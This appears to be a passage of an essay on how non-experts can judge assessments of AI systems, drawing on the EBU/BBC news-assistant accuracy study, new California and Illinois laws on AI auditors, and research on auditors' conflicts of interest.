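| The experts' arguments | Who answers the other side's objections better? | The better debater may be wrong |
| Agreement from other experts | How many experts take each side? | They may all rely on the same evidence |
| Other experts' opinions of them, including credentials | Who has certified them? | The novice has to trust the certifier |
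| Interests and biases | Who gains from the answer? | Both sides may have something to gain |
| Track record | How often have they been right? | There may be no record |

Goldman thought that track records might be the best of these. Someone who knows no astronomy cannot calculate when an eclipse will happen, but can look up on the day and see whether the astronomer was right. Breast screening has a similar check, because some of the cancers that radiologists and AI miss are found before the next screening, as interval cancers. Most people who assess AI have no comparable record yet.

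### Ten opinions from one set of data

Agreement among experts is easy to overrate. Suppose a vendor's test data look good for every safe system, but also for one in five unsafe ones. An expert who reads the data approves 95% of systems whose data look good and 5% of those whose data look bad. The expert therefore approves a safe system with probability 0.95 and an unsafe one with probability 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.23. If the system had a 50% chance of being safe beforehand, one approval raises that to

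0.95 / (0.95 + 0.23) ≈ 80.5%

If nine more experts read the same data and all approve, the chance rises only to 83.3%. Their agreement makes it very unlikely that the first expert misread the data, but misleading data would mislead all ten, so adding more readers cannot raise the chance any further. A second expert who collected separate data, with the same error rates, would raise it to about 94%.

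A buyer who sees ten endorsements of an AI system should ask how many of the endorsers ran their own tests. If none did, a careful test by one outsider with access to the system would give the buyer more evidence than another ten such endorsements.

### Journalists who scored news assistants

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, organised a test in which the assessors did collect their own data. The EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports how 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They asked 30 core questions, all chosen from questions that audiences had really asked, in late May and early June 2025. Journalists then rated 2,709 of the answers on five criteria:

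- accuracy, including the accuracy of direct quotations
- sourcing, or whether the cited source supports the claim
- whether the answer separates opinion from fact
- editorialisation, which means adding a point of view that the cited source does not express
- context, or whether a non-expert would get a complete and fair picture

For each criterion, journalists rated an answer as having no problem, some problem or a significant problem. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers.

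| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Gemini's sourcing accounts for much of the headline figure. The other three assistants averaged about 34%. In one of its worst answers, Gemini presented jokes from a satirical Radio France programme as fact when asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. It linked to a video from a British newspaper that contained none of the information.

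An answer could count toward the 45% just for citing no sources, so the figure is not an ordinary error rate. Journalists found significant accuracy problems in 20% of answers. But the German broadcaster DW, which took part in the study, reported that assistants "misrepresent news content 45% of the time". People who rely on experts usually read a summary like DW's, so they can be misled even when the experts are careful.

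The results for individual questions are more useful for deciding when to use an assistant. Journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, but in 47% of answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar and 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. Assistants did worst on stories that changed quickly or needed careful attribution. They refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, including extra ones that broadcasters added, so users got almost no warning from refusals.

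### Objections to the news test

The broadcasters had something to gain from a bad result. Assistants compete with them for readers, and the EBU and BBC used the study to call for action by regulators and more control over how AI companies use their journalism. That is a good reason to have people without a stake in the result rescore some of the answers, but not to dismiss the study, because the criteria and many of the answers are public. The BBC also weakened its own case by reporting that the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in its earlier study to 37% in its part of the new one.

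Each question also began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting, as in "Use DW sources where possible". Few people ask for news this way. The request may have caused more sourcing errors by leading assistants to credit a broadcaster with things it had not reported, or it may have improved answers by directing assistants to good journalism. Asking some of the questions without the request would show which effect was larger.

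Another gap is that journalists rated only the assistants' answers, not news articles. Some articles also lack context or blur opinion and fact, so without ratings for articles, it is hard to say how much worse off a reader is with an assistant. Comparing the two would be most useful for the context criterion, on which good editors often disagree.

The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no repeat appears to have been published in 2026. Companies have since changed the models behind these assistants, so the figures for each product are now mostly of historical interest.

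### Two California laws on AI auditors

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two laws that may create a profession of AI auditors. One of them, SB 813, sets up a category of assessors called independent verification organisations. By 2028, a state agency must decide how companies, universities, non-profits and individuals can qualify for this role. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical expertise, can identify an AI system's risks and choose suitable ways to measure them, and are independent of the companies they assess.

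Hiring one of these organisations is voluntary, according to the office of Senator McNerney, the law's author. Developers may still want an audit because it could help them if someone sues over harm from an AI system. An audit done to one of the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," such a case.

An early version of the bill would have protected developers much more. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which tracks the bill's changes, courts would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved body had certified the model before the injury, unless the injured person proved otherwise. That would have made certificates very valuable and given developers a strong incentive to look for a lenient certifier. The enacted rule weakens this incentive. It also refers to an audit having taken place and does not require a good result, so an injured person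 could presumably point to an audit that found a fault the developer never fixed.

The second law, AB 1405, covers a wider group. From 2029, anyone who sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" in California must register with the state. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. Auditors must describe their methods and the basis for any claim that those methods are accurate. They may not audit their own work or assign anyone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months.

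Registration does not test an auditor's competence, and the state must publish a notice that it does not endorse the auditors on the list. At a hearing on an earlier draft, a witness for the California Chamber of Commerce warned that a register without clear standards would "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal, a site that covers public meetings. A supporter of the bill said at the same hearing that businesses depend on audited financial statements and that registered auditors could give the public similar confidence in AI. The Chamber's concern was reasonable, since the final law requires auditors to follow recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". SB 813 may help to produce those standards, because it also requires working groups on standards, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

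### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois passed a stricter law two months earlier. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of large AI developers. It applies to companies with revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires these developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. These are risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than a billion dollars of damage, in one incident. The law covers only certain causes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Each year, an outside auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied.

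| | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may assess | Auditors whom the state designates as experts | Any registered auditor | A competent auditor with no financial tie to the developer |
| Must developers have an audit? | No | No | Yes, every year |
| What assessors examine | The risks of an AI system | Controls needed to comply with state law | Compliance with rules on catastrophic risk |
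| Who pays | Usually the company assessed | Usually the company assessed | The developer |
| Who sees the findings | The law does not say | The company audited | The public, with redactions |
| Legal effect | The audit is relevant in a lawsuit over harm | None specified for the developer | A fine for having no audit |

The Illinois auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. Some secrecy is sensible, since the documents might help someone steal a model. But if auditors can't keep copies, disputed findings will be harder for them to defend later and harder for outsiders to check.

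The penalty for skipping an audit is at most $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Only the state's Attorney General can seek a penalty. For the smallest company the law covers, the first fine would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue. A large developer may worry more about bad publicity, especially if its competitors have all published their reports.

### Good answers and good procedures

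The journalists and the Illinois auditors assess different things. The journalists could report how often an assistant's answers to 30 news questions had significant problems, but not whether its developer would notice if the next version were worse. An auditor under the Illinois law can report whether a developer follows its own safety plan. That doesn't establish whether the developer's chatbot gets facts right, such as the death toll of an earthquake, though someone who reads that a company has passed an "independent AI audit" could easily assume it does.

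A developer can also pass an audit of its procedures when the procedures are weak. The Illinois law lists ten subjects that a developer's plan must address, such as how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, but the developer sets the thresholds. If it sets them too high, it can follow the plan perfectly and still release a dangerous model. An auditor who thought the thresholds were too high would be more useful to the public by saying so in the report, even though the law mainly requires auditors to assess compliance.

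Procedures do have the advantage of applying to models that don't exist yet. A score for a news assistant may be out of date after the next update, but a rule requiring the developer to test every new model for its ability to help build weapons still applies. For rare disasters, there may be little choice but to rely on procedures, because nobody can estimate a model's rate of catastrophic failures by waiting for some to happen.

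Patients, lawyers and office workers mostly need evidence about an AI system's output. A hospital choosing software to summarise patients' records would learn more from a few hundred summaries that clinicians had checked than from an audit of the developer's plan to prevent its AI from helping people make biological weapons. The hospital might still want to know whether the vendor reports faults and announces changes to the model, which an audit of procedures could check.

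### Assessors with something to gain

Both states allow a company to pay the people who assess it. Both also ban fees that depend on the result, although California's AB 1405 does so less explicitly, by prohibiting interests that would impair an auditor's independence. An auditor on a fixed fee still wants the company to hire it again the next year. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the enacted law bars the people doing the audit from seeking a job there only while they are working on it.

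Investors rely on financial auditors who are paid by the companies they audit, but this doesn't mean that the payment is harmless. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested an alternative in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid from a central fund and subject to repeat measurements by someone else. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the legal limit, and the factories polluted less.

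The same approach should work for AI audits that have a measurable result, such as the share of news answers with a false claim. It would be harder to apply to a judgement that a developer has "substantially complied" with its plan, because a second auditor might honestly disagree. Assigning auditors at random would still remove their incentive to please the customer, but it would require a large enough pool of auditors who understand frontier models, which may not exist by 2028.

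A novice can also consider what an assessor stands to gain. Broadcasters gain from finding fault with news assistants, while an auditor who hopes to be rehired benefits from a favorable report. Praise from broadcasters, such as the BBC's report of improvement, would therefore deserve extra weight, as would criticism from the paid auditor.

### Assessments of old versions

The answers were more than four months old when the EBU and BBC published their results. An annual audit also goes out of date if a developer releases several models a year. The Illinois law partly addresses this by requiring large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model and to state how far outside evaluators were involved. Buyers can then at least find out whether outsiders tested the version on sale.

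Frequent retesting need not take very much of journalists' time. If a journalist needs ten minutes to rate an answer, rating all 2,709 takes about 450 hours, or roughly 20 hours for each broadcaster. A smaller test would often be enough. With about 400 answers from an assistant before an update and 400 after it, researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in its problem rate from 45% to 35%. They would need to replace some questions each time, since news goes out of date and developers could train their models on published questions.

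Vendors could help by announcing when they change a model and keeping the old one available until someone has assessed the new one. If they don't, the date of an assessment is a user's best indication of whether it still applies. An assessment from before the last major update is still some evidence about which kinds of questions are hard, but poor evidence about how often the current version gets them wrong.

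### When the experts disagree

Relying on expert groups is hardest when competent ones reach opposite conclusions. Utah's Medical Licensing Board, for example, wanted to suspend AI prescription renewals that state officials considered safe. If the two sides disagree about how much evidence is enough, it helps more to ask what results would change each side's mind, and whether anyone is collecting them, than to count the experts on each side.

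A user may have to decide before then. Suppose two equally credible experts estimate a system's rate of serious errors at one in 100 and one in 10,000. A user who gives the estimates equal weight should expect about one serious error in 200 tasks, which is much closer to the higher estimate. A $10 check that catches 80% of these errors is worthwhile if an error costs more than $1,250 under the higher estimate, $125,000 under the lower one, or about $2,500 under the average. When experts disagree this much, it usually makes sense to keep checking unless errors are cheap.

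A company could abuse this reasoning by producing a pessimistic estimate to block a competitor's product, and a profession could do the same to protect its income. The user should give the two experts equal weight only if they seem equally credible, based on Goldman's questions about their interests and track records.

### Conditions for delegated trust

Relying on a group's assessment without checking the system oneself seems reasonable when most of the following are true:

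- The group tested the task that the user has in mind, in a similar setting.
- It collected at least some of the evidence itself.
- It would not lose money or future work by reporting a bad result.
- It named the version it tested, and that version or a very similar one is still in use.
- It published its methods, results and limitations, so that other experts could object.
- It has a record of finding faults that were really there.

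A user can relax these conditions when mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo. An old test by a group with a stake in the result may be enough for someone who wants to know how many countries are hosting the World Cup. A hospital that plans to stop reviewing an AI system's prescriptions should want all six conditions met.

The news test met the first two conditions well for people who ask assistants about current events, but it is now out of date, and the broadcasters had an interest in the result. The Illinois audits should produce more recent reports, at least partly public, but will not cover the tasks most people use AI for. Neither state requires auditors to show how well they detect faults. California could test this before it designates anyone under SB 813 by giving applicants company records with known violations and publishing the share each applicant caught.
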